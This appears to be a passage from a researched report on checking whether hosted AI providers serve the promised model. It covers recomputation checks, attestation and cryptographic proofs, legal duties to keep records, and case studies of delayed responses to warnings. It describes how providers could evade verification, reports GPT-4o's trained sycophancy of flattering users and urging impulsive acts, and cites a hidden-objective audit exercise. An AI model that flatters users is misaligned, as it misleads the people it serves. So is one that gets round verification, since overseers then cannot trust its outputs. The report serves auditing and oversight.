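If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.20 for "covered" and 5.19 for "excluded", and the provider returned "excluded". Rounding could easily cause the gap of 0.01. If the provider had returned a token with a total of 2.10, the gap would be 3.10, which rounding is very unlikely to cause. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with the one from setups it knows to be honest.

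In trials on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The method detected four-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder compression of the model's working memory took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The hardest case was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model. The standard score couldn't reliably detect this change when the honest setups included several types of hardware.

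The verifier also has to decide what counts as running a model honestly. For the largest model, one widely used software package used the right weights and settings, but its answers differed from the reference about as much as answers produced with a compressed working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main comparison and argued that users must decide whether such differences matter.

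The check takes little compute because a model can process a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one. A verifier can also check only a small sample of traffic, since a lasting fault shows up throughout the traffic.

*DiFR* includes a second method that needs only two tokens to detect four-bit compression of the model and doesn't require a shared seed. The provider records the model's internal values while generating the answer and sends a compressed copy of them with it. The verifier then compares this copy with values it computes itself. However, a provider could cheat by writing the answer with a small model and then running the finished text through the right one to get valid values. This takes extra computation, but perhaps less than writing the answer with the right model.

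*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software meant to remove the uncertainty about rounding. The software imitates every rounding decision of four types of Nvidia chip, and researchers used it on an ordinary processor to predict a model's exact outputs. The provider has to report its hardware, its software versions and how many requests it processed together. The check is then pass or fail, and a false report about the hardware should also show up as a mismatch.

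All these methods require the weights, so the insurer can't use them on a closed model. The developer could use them to monitor its own servers or those of a cloud company that hosts its model, and in principle an embedded evaluator could too. With an open model, a customer can already turn off random sampling and check the answers, but a dishonest host could run the right model only for requests with that setting.

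### Attestation by the chip

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what a server is running without recomputing anything. Some chips can run software in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. As the software and weights load, the system calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one bit of the original does. The chip signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If they match, the customer sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

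Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running a model with 8 billion parameters. Output fell 15% with a single request, from 117 to 99 tokens a second, but only 3% with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943. Busy services are closer to the second case. The trial doesn't establish the slowdown for a model that has to be split across many chips.

Attestation gives a stronger guarantee than a test of outputs, because a provider can't pass it by treating auditors specially. But the customer needs to know which hashes to expect. For an open model, anyone can calculate them from the published weights. For a closed model, the customer has to take the first hash from the developer. After that, an unchanged hash shows that the weights are the same as before, which would let the customer verify the provider's promise that a version is "pinned".

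The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that current designs don't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic has served Claude on both.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the secret numbers it used. In theory, a developer could use one to prove that a closed model produced a particular answer, without anyone having to trust the developer or a chip manufacturer.

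The obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model, and another that would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Newer systems are much faster, but according to Song, the most efficient of them takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server to process the same text. The proofs also apply to a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. Its answers sometimes differ from those of the model customers use, and when they do, an honest provider can't produce a valid proof.

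Song's design checks only a sample of the work. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens without revealing any of them. While the model answers a request, the software records its intermediate results. The provider then commits to that record, and a formula uses the commitment to choose k pieces of the calculation for checking, so the provider can't pick them. It proves that each chosen piece is correct to within normal rounding. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, then:

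chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the calculation were wrong, ten checks would detect the error 99.9% of the time. Song uses 105 because a cheating provider could keep altering its record and retrying in private until the formula that selects pieces to check chose only correct ones. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is about one in two trillion. The full design makes 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in all. To detect errors as reliably when only a tenth of the calculation is wrong, it would need 2,073 checks, about 6.6 times as many.

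With the standard 315 checks, the guarantee applies only when at least half the calculation or half the tokens are wrong. That would cover a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that cheats on less than half of each answer. The proof also doesn't cover separate safety filters or whether what a tool returns is true.

The design is far from routine use. *FlashProve-Next* is the work of a single independent researcher, Song. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, using 153 checks instead of 315. Song also says that part of the argument for the fastest version's secrecy is unfinished.

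### Why the right model can still do bad work

Even a perfect proof that the named model ran would not show whether its answers are good. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and it would still have missed them if every score had come with such a proof.

The insurer's assistant could also fail even if all its proofs are valid. Its search tool might return last year's policy, causing the intended model to give a wrong answer about a flood exclusion. The approved software might itself contain a serving fault, and attestation would then confirm that the faulty software is running. Recomputing the answers would reveal that fault only if the verifier's own copy of the software didn't have it.

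Proof of identity still helps find the cause of a problem. If the insurer sees more wrong drafts and the provider can prove that neither the weights nor the hidden prompt has changed, the insurer can concentrate on its harness, the serving software and the claims.

### Who can demand records in Europe

A deployer usually gets only the records that its contract promises, so it needs to negotiate for them before anything goes wrong. For example, an insurer could ask for notice of every change to the model and serving software, a minimum retention period for routing records, and access to those records after an incident.

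The European Union's AI Act requires some records by law, mainly for "high-risk" systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
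| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most widespread harms |

These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

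Even then, the duties may not help the insurer much. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not household claims. The Act also uses "provider" for whoever puts a system into service under its own name. Because the insurer built its own assistant, it would be the provider, and most of the duties in the table would fall on it. Its logging duty covers only logs "under its control", which excludes the cloud company's routing records. For high-risk systems, however, Article 25 requires suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

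Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language model inside the assistant, have separate duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The insurer can't use these powers, though a company that builds a system on such a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office.

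### What American bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but applies the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own. Under the guidance, a bank should understand how a vendor's model works and what data went into it, have someone validate the model, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

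The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It gives a bank no right to a vendor's records, although a bank can cite it when negotiating a contract.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit scoring model but not a language model that summarises loan applications. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded tools, and KPMG notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

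### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only if the company admits to having them. In 2019, a Tesla Model S hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside their parked car in Key Largo, Florida. She died, and he was seriously injured. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reports the families' claim that the car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

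The car's records could help establish what Autopilot had detected before the crash. Tesla maintained that it couldn't find the data. But Electrek (2025), a trade publication that strongly criticized Tesla's conduct, cites trial transcripts showing that the car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" to the company's server within about three minutes.

The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. According to The Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData (2025), he examined a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

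The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The recovered files prove that the data existed and that Tesla had received it, but they can't by themselves show whether anyone at Tesla concealed it on purpose.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded more than $240 million. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, notes that $200 million was punitive and that Tesla vowed to appeal. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the alleged deletion when discussing the punitive award, but the plaintiffs had also attacked Autopilot's design and name, so nobody can tell from the total how much the missing data mattered.

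The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because a second copy of the data had survived in the wrecked car. The safety expert Philip Koopman, in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), advises anyone with a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the car's computer. An insurer that uses a hosted model has no such computer to protect, and the provider may routinely delete its routing records long before the first appeal arrives. As soon as it suspects a fault, the insurer can ask the provider in writing to preserve those records, which is the nearest equivalent to securing the computer.

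## How early warnings were received in documented cases

An insurer has reason to ask a provider for records only once somebody suspects a fault. The first sign is often a complaint, which the people who receive it have to weigh against test results that look fine. There are detailed accounts of how people handled this for three AI services and for Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Horizon is conventional software, but the Post Office also depended on another company for its internals.

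### Claude, August to September 2025

The first of the three serving faults that affected Claude in 2025 was a routing error. Anthropic had configured separate servers in preparation for letting its Sonnet 4 model take in up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers and got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post-mortem why the servers handled short requests badly. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

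Those percentages understate how many people encountered the fault. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if each request had a constant, independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Misrouting was much rarer on outside clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's platform. Customers using the same model could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports of its quality.

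The second fault was a configuration mistake on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that didn't belong, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a piece of code.

Anthropic introduced the third fault, in token selection, while fixing something else. Before Claude picks a token at random, the serving software ranks the candidates and keeps only the most probable, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. On TPUs, some steps in the ranking used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. Probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so tokens with those probabilities tie in the 16-bit steps but not in the 32-bit ones. When the steps identified different tokens as the most probable, the software sometimes dropped the most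 probable one. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024, in requests at temperature zero, and had added a workaround.

In late August 2025 (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed a proper repair and removed the workaround. The workaround had been masking another bug, in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain model configurations and batch sizes, this method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. A batch is the group of requests a server processes together, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

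Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic's staff struggled to distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's other evidence was reassuring. Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, had its engineers try the model, and released new versions to a small group first.

Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations were noisy and said that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may read the error message, correct itself and pass the test, but a real user would have waited longer and paid for the extra tokens. The routing error was also too rare for most tests to find. It affected 0.8% of requests, so about four questions in a 500-question benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers, and only if the benchmark ran on the live service. Anthropic promised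 afterwards to run its evaluations there continuously.

The overlapping faults were even harder to diagnose because each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random inconsistency. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. By then the reports were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation.

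Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and had installed the correction on all platforms by 18 September. It reversed the configuration mistake on 2 September, after eight days. It withdrew the token-selection change from Haiku 3.5, where engineers had first seen the bug, after nine or ten days. It did not withdraw the change from Opus 3 until 12 September, when staff noticed user reports that fitted the same bug.

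### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic deliberately made all three changes behind the Claude Code complaints, although one contained a bug. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen.

The second change, on 26 March, affected Claude's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally sends back with each request so that the reasons for previous choices remain available to the model. The service caches recent requests to make follow-up requests cheaper, and removes them after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then start keeping it again. Because of the bug, it cleared the reasoning at every turn until the session ended.

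Suppose a programmer works all morning, takes a long lunch and sends ten more requests in the afternoon. By the last one, Claude should have had the whole afternoon's reasoning, but it had only the most recent block. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The constant clearing also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly.

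For the third change, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt on 16 April. Claude was to use no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail.

Soon after the first change, users began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March and, as in 2025, found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. It also had test results favouring the lower effort setting, which had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks. It first responded by adding startup notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium effort. They may have been content with it or may not have noticed.

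Before the post-mortem came out on 23 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said publicly that he knew of no internal change that could explain the decline. The caching bug was probably active when he wrote, since he began replying within days of Stella Laurenzo's complaint on 2 April and Anthropic did not fix the bug until 10 April. Nothing suggests that he was hiding it, but the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, so even a sincere answer could be a poor guide to whether anything had changed.

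Anthropic's staff didn't discover the caching bug through their own use of Claude Code. It arose only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and some staff ran a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An experiment on the company's internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce, as did an unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers who tried the public version therefore missed it too. The faulty code had already passed automated tests and several reviews by people and software.

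Anthropic later asked two of its models to review that code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the surrounding code for context, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that such a review would prevent the next fault, because Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms.

Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, after 34 days, because customers preferred higher effort. The caching bug lasted 15 days. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the program or posted reproducible examples with helping to find the problems.

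The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit after four days. Anthropic picked this result from a larger set, so chance may account for part of the drop, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

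An outside auditor would have struggled to detect a fault of this size. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means 3 percentage points. If success fell from 85% to 82%, the auditor would have needed about 2,400 attempts with the line and another 2,400 without it. At 500 tasks a day, collecting the first set would have taken almost five days, and the line was gone by then.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

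In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses focused too much on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check.

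The first warning came before the release. Experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, and some felt this one was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against generally good results from its standard evaluations and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the update. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It decided to launch because of the users' reactions, and later conceded that this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and user trials.

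The trial was also poorly suited to detecting this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on that measure even if its advice was bad.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The first fix came three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

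OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so an organisation whose staff noticed a change in ChatGPT that weekend had no announcement to check their impressions against.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu, the provider, built and ran Horizon, the system that records sales and cash in Britain's post offices. The Post Office, the deployer, began installing it in about September 1999. The statutory Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in the system could make a branch's accounts show false losses or gains. The Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to prosecute the postmasters who ran its branches and to hold them liable for missing money. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses.

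Some Fujitsu employees knew before the system was installed that it could produce false figures, and postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they started using it. According to Computer Weekly, a subpostmaster named Kelly told the inquiry that Fujitsu had reproduced a bug he reported, said it already knew about it, and answered no when he asked whether it would warn other branches. Postmasters who had problems were also told that nobody else did, which made it hard to discover a pattern.

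In August 2011, the Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, rated the need for better oversight of Fujitsu as "High" in its *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011). The Post Office struggled to get assurance about the systems Fujitsu ran, especially after Fujitsu moved some of the work to another part of its business. The standard solution was an independent report on Fujitsu's controls, but Fujitsu had indicated that this would cost too much.

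The auditors also checked 25 user accounts that could install changes on the live system and found that 11 should not have had this access. Nine of those 11 belonged to people who had left Fujitsu. Nobody independently reviewed a full list of the changes that had gone live. However, the auditors were examining the company's financial accounts as a whole, and they did not claim in the letter that any branch's figures were wrong.

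On 27 September 2011, the audit partner, Angus Grant, met Alice Perkins, the new chair of the Post Office. The BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair was told of IT risks in 2011* describes her handwritten note of the meeting. Grant called Horizon "a real risk for us", asked whether it captured data accurately, and mentioned that people suspected of fraud blamed the system. Perkins told the inquiry she had taken this to be about the auditors' ability to audit the accounts. She accepted that she had been wrong not to connect it with what was happening in branches.

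That December, Chris Day argued that Horizon could be trusted in a paper for the audit committee of Royal Mail, then the Post Office's parent company. The inquiry has since published the paper, Royal Mail's *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* (2024). Day wrote that the Post Office was "fully confident" in the system and attributed the missing money to theft in the branches. He reported that Ernst & Young had been able to rely on the system's controls after extra testing, and that Fujitsu and the Post Office had dealt with all ten of the firm's main findings.

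Day also pointed to Horizon's technical safeguards, such as a unique sequence number for every transaction and a checksum, a value that changes if somebody alters the record. These protect a record from loss and tampering, but they don't ensure that it was correct when it was made. Suppose the software recorded one £500 cash delivery twice. Each entry could have its own number and a valid checksum, and the books would balance, but the branch would appear to be £500 short.

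Day's other main argument was that the Post Office had succeeded in court. Defendants who blamed Horizon had either pleaded guilty or lost, and judges had spoken supportively of the system. But the Post Office had won those cases with Horizon's own transaction logs, so the convictions weren't independent evidence that the logs were right.

Overturning the Post Office's position took a lawsuit by about 555 claimants. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) records that the Post Office still called the system robust and blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime. Partway through the trial, the Post Office asked the High Court judge, Fraser, to step down, and he refused. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Fraser accepted the claimants' main contentions without reservation in two judgments. The second came in December 2019, 20 years after the first branches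 got Horizon and eight years after the auditors' letter.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not finished. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make such errors, but he has yet to set out the evidence for this finding. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* on 8 July that he would publish the five remaining volumes together, but not for some months. He also has to warn the people and institutions he intends to criticise, and he may change or drop a criticism after hearing from them. In mid-November 2026, the inquiry's website still offered only the first volume.

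In the AI cases, Anthropic and OpenAI describe staff who drew the wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. Some people at Fujitsu, by contrast, already had the right information, and according to Williams, so did some at the Post Office.

### Comparing the delays

| Case | First warning | What outweighed it | What changed the outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Users' reports in early August | Benchmarks, spot checks, normal variation in feedback | More frequent and persistent reports | Routing error: 30 days to the fix, 44 to its full installation. Configuration mistake: 8 days. Token selection: 9 to 18 days |
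| Claude Code, 2026 | Users' reports in early March | Internal tests, code reviews, staff's own use | Customers' preferences, reproducible examples, broader tests | Effort setting: 34 days. Caching bug: 15 days. Length limit: 4 days |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Testers' unease before release | Standard evaluations and a small user trial | Feedback after full release | 3 days to the first remedy, about 5 to the full one |
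| Horizon, from 1999 | Fujitsu employees' knowledge before installation; postmasters' complaints soon after | Technical safeguards and earlier convictions | A lawsuit by about 555 claimants | About 20 years to the court's ruling |

The delays measure different things. Anthropic knew about the lower effort setting from the first day, so the 34 days are how long it took to reverse that choice. The caching bug's 15 days include more than a week of looking for the cause. The count for GPT-4o starts at the release because OpenAI doesn't say when its testers first felt uneasy. Horizon's delay ends at a court judgment because the system had many bugs over the years and no single date of repair.

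Some of the difference is probably due to how visible each fault was. GPT-4o's flattery was plain to anyone who read its answers, the update reached all users within two days, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. A misrouted Claude request produced what looked like an ordinary bad answer. A postmaster could see that the branch's cash didn't match the accounts but had no way to find out why.

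Incentives also differed. Anthropic and OpenAI risked losing customers if they ignored a real fault. The Post Office was demanding money from the people who complained, and accepting their explanation would have undermined its claims against them.

### Complaints without a confirmed fault

The complaints in all four cases turned out to be justified, but this is partly because companies write post-mortems about faults they have confirmed. Suppose a provider receives 50 waves of complaints, and five of them come from real faults. If it confirms four of the five and publishes an account of each, every published case will involve justified complaints, even though only five of the 50 waves were justified.

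One wave of complaints, about GPT-4 in 2023, led to no confirmed serving fault. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the tests that seemed to support the complaints were evidence of changed behaviour, not of lost ability. Users whose workflows broke had good reason to complain, but the evidence did not support the inference that GPT-4 had become less capable.

A wave of complaints can also mix real and mistaken signals. In April 2026, Claude Code did have faults, but some users cited a drop in a benchmark score that one researcher attributed to a change in the benchmark's tasks. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic suspected that the token-selection bug had also affected Sonnet 4. It investigated extensively and could not reproduce the bug there, but withdrew the change from that model as a precaution. Nobody can tell whether any complaints about Sonnet 4 came from this bug, because the routing error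 and the configuration mistake affected the same model in the same weeks.

An investigation can fail to find a real fault. A bug that depends on batch size, for example, may annoy thousands of people for a week and disappear with the next software release before anyone reproduces it. Other faults cause no complaints, for instance because the wrong answers look plausible. Post-mortems leave out both kinds of fault, as well as false alarms, so they can't show how often complaints are right or how often real faults lead to complaints.

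The published delays have a similar bias. They make typical delays look longer than they are, because a fault that engineers repair in ten minutes may get two lines on a status page and no post-mortem. They also leave out faults that nobody has found yet, which makes typical delays look shorter, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The same problem affects the lesson OpenAI drew from its testers' unease, which was to give such impressions more weight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by then, but it doesn't report what testers felt about the others. Their unease would have been an excellent signal if they had felt it only about this update, but no help in picking out the bad one if they had felt that all five were slightly off.

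Even selected cases can disprove a general claim, so the 2025 faults are enough to show that good benchmark results don't guarantee that a service is working properly. Estimating how much a wave of complaints should worry an auditor requires a list of every wave, including those where no fault was found. The insurer could keep such a list for its own assistant by recording each handler's complaint on the day it arrives and adding the outcome later.

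### What a company's own account can establish

The accounts of the three AI cases come from the companies that caused the faults, and are most credible where they harm the company. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that it had launched GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, so the disclosure is probably true. Customers can also check some details. A developer who kept Claude's answers from the last week of August 2025 could search them for stray Thai or Chinese characters, and one who kept Claude Code's logs could see whether it became less forgetful after the version that Anthropic says fixed the caching bug.

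Outsiders can't check most of the figures in Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem, such as the 0.8% of requests misrouted, because only Anthropic has the routing records. They also can't check that the list of faults is complete. Anthropic said in the post-mortem that it never reduces Claude's quality because of demand or server load. That is a claim about its intentions, and a change in load balancing did make the answers worse for some users. The post-mortem offers no independent evidence for the claim, although the faults it describes would explain the complaints without any deliberate reduction.

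A company's first account may also leave out something important. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days before its longer account, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It didn't mention the testers' unease or the decision to launch anyway. Everything in it may have been true, but a reader who stopped there would have concluded that OpenAI had no warning before the release.

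Accounts written afterwards are weakest on what people thought at the time, because the writers know how events turned out. Documents from before the outcome don't have this problem. Day's 2011 paper is strong evidence of the reasons the Post Office gave for trusting Horizon, and its mistakes make it more useful for that purpose. Perkins's note is good evidence of what Grant told her, but her explanation of how she understood it came years later, when she was questioned in public about why she hadn't acted.

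## Research on why warnings are discounted

The people in these cases had their own reasons for dismissing warnings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 to find out more generally what makes it difficult to monitor AI systems already in use. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended. Rao and colleagues combined notes from the workshops with a review of 87 papers in NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026.

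Participants said they couldn't see enough of the systems they were supposed to monitor. One complained that they couldn't see what outside companies' applications would do with customers' data, or whether those applications could be trusted. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An insurer that suspects a fault in a provider's model usually has no training data either.

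Companies also share information poorly. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless deployers monitor this and report back, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent such reports. Some participants didn't know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. A deployer that never hears about other companies' incidents may treat its own as a one-off. Postmasters similarly struggled to discover that other branches had the same trouble with Horizon.

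Participants saw few incentives to report incidents and described a developer culture of moving fast, even where mistakes have serious consequences. Monitoring also costs money, and one participant doubted that customers would pay for it unless someone first convinced them they needed it.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with it. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

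NIST AI 800-4 records opinions, so it can't establish how common any of these problems is. A complaint in it may come from one person or from fifty. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 worked for deployers or distribution platforms, although people could choose more than one role. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the attendance is uncertain because the figures for the three workshops add up to 216 but the total given is over 250.

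### How many hospitals test their models

American hospitals provide some of the few figures on how often deployers check the AI they use. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models. Using their own patients' data, 61% of these hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them.

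In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested it for accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement since Nong and colleagues' figure comes from counting differently. The survey asks hospitals what proportion of their models they have tested, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts only hospitals that tested most or all of them. Nong and colleagues probably counted in a similar way, because their figures are close to the 2023 results on that stricter count.

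| Type of check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | Not asked | 79% |

Hospitals that already tested some models therefore seem to be testing more of them, while the share that test none has barely changed.

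In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested any model for accuracy, and about 3% reported no testing. The chief information officer typically answered the survey, so a warning about one of these models might have reached someone who didn't know whether test results existed. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and the published figures don't measure how good the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results. The American Hospital Association's latest questionnaire (2026) asks about AI again.

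### What engineers do with alerts

Interviews with the engineers who run machine-learning systems better show what happens after an alarm. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, e-commerce and technology. They classed four of the groups as early-stage, which they define partly by basic tracking that the team rarely acts on.

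Alarms often gave engineers too little information to act on. A shift in a model's predictions could come from a corrupted table, a sales campaign or an ordinary fluctuation, and many teams had no measurements from earlier stages of the system to help them tell which. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in its data collection software. Sometimes the necessary evidence already existed. One engineer said his team recorded every configuration version but did not automatically compare those records with sudden changes in the data.

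Adding more measurements made some of this easier but also produced more false alarms. One team responded only when several measures changed together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions shifted. Other teams relied on people. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," meaning that colleagues got in touch when an output looked wrong. This works badly for errors that look plausible. The same group had taken a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

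*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. About 40% said finding and fixing a fault took from three days to more than a week. Some complained about false alarms and the difficulty of setting thresholds, but only 34% answered the question about challenges, so the survey can't show how common alert fatigue is.

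Engineers sometimes turn alerts off. In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), one engineer described people "getting bombed with these alerts". Another described an internal tool for reducing the noise, and gave the example of an alert that had fired about 1,000 times and that engineers ignored 45% of the time. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), warns that engineers who silence alerts could miss real drops in performance.

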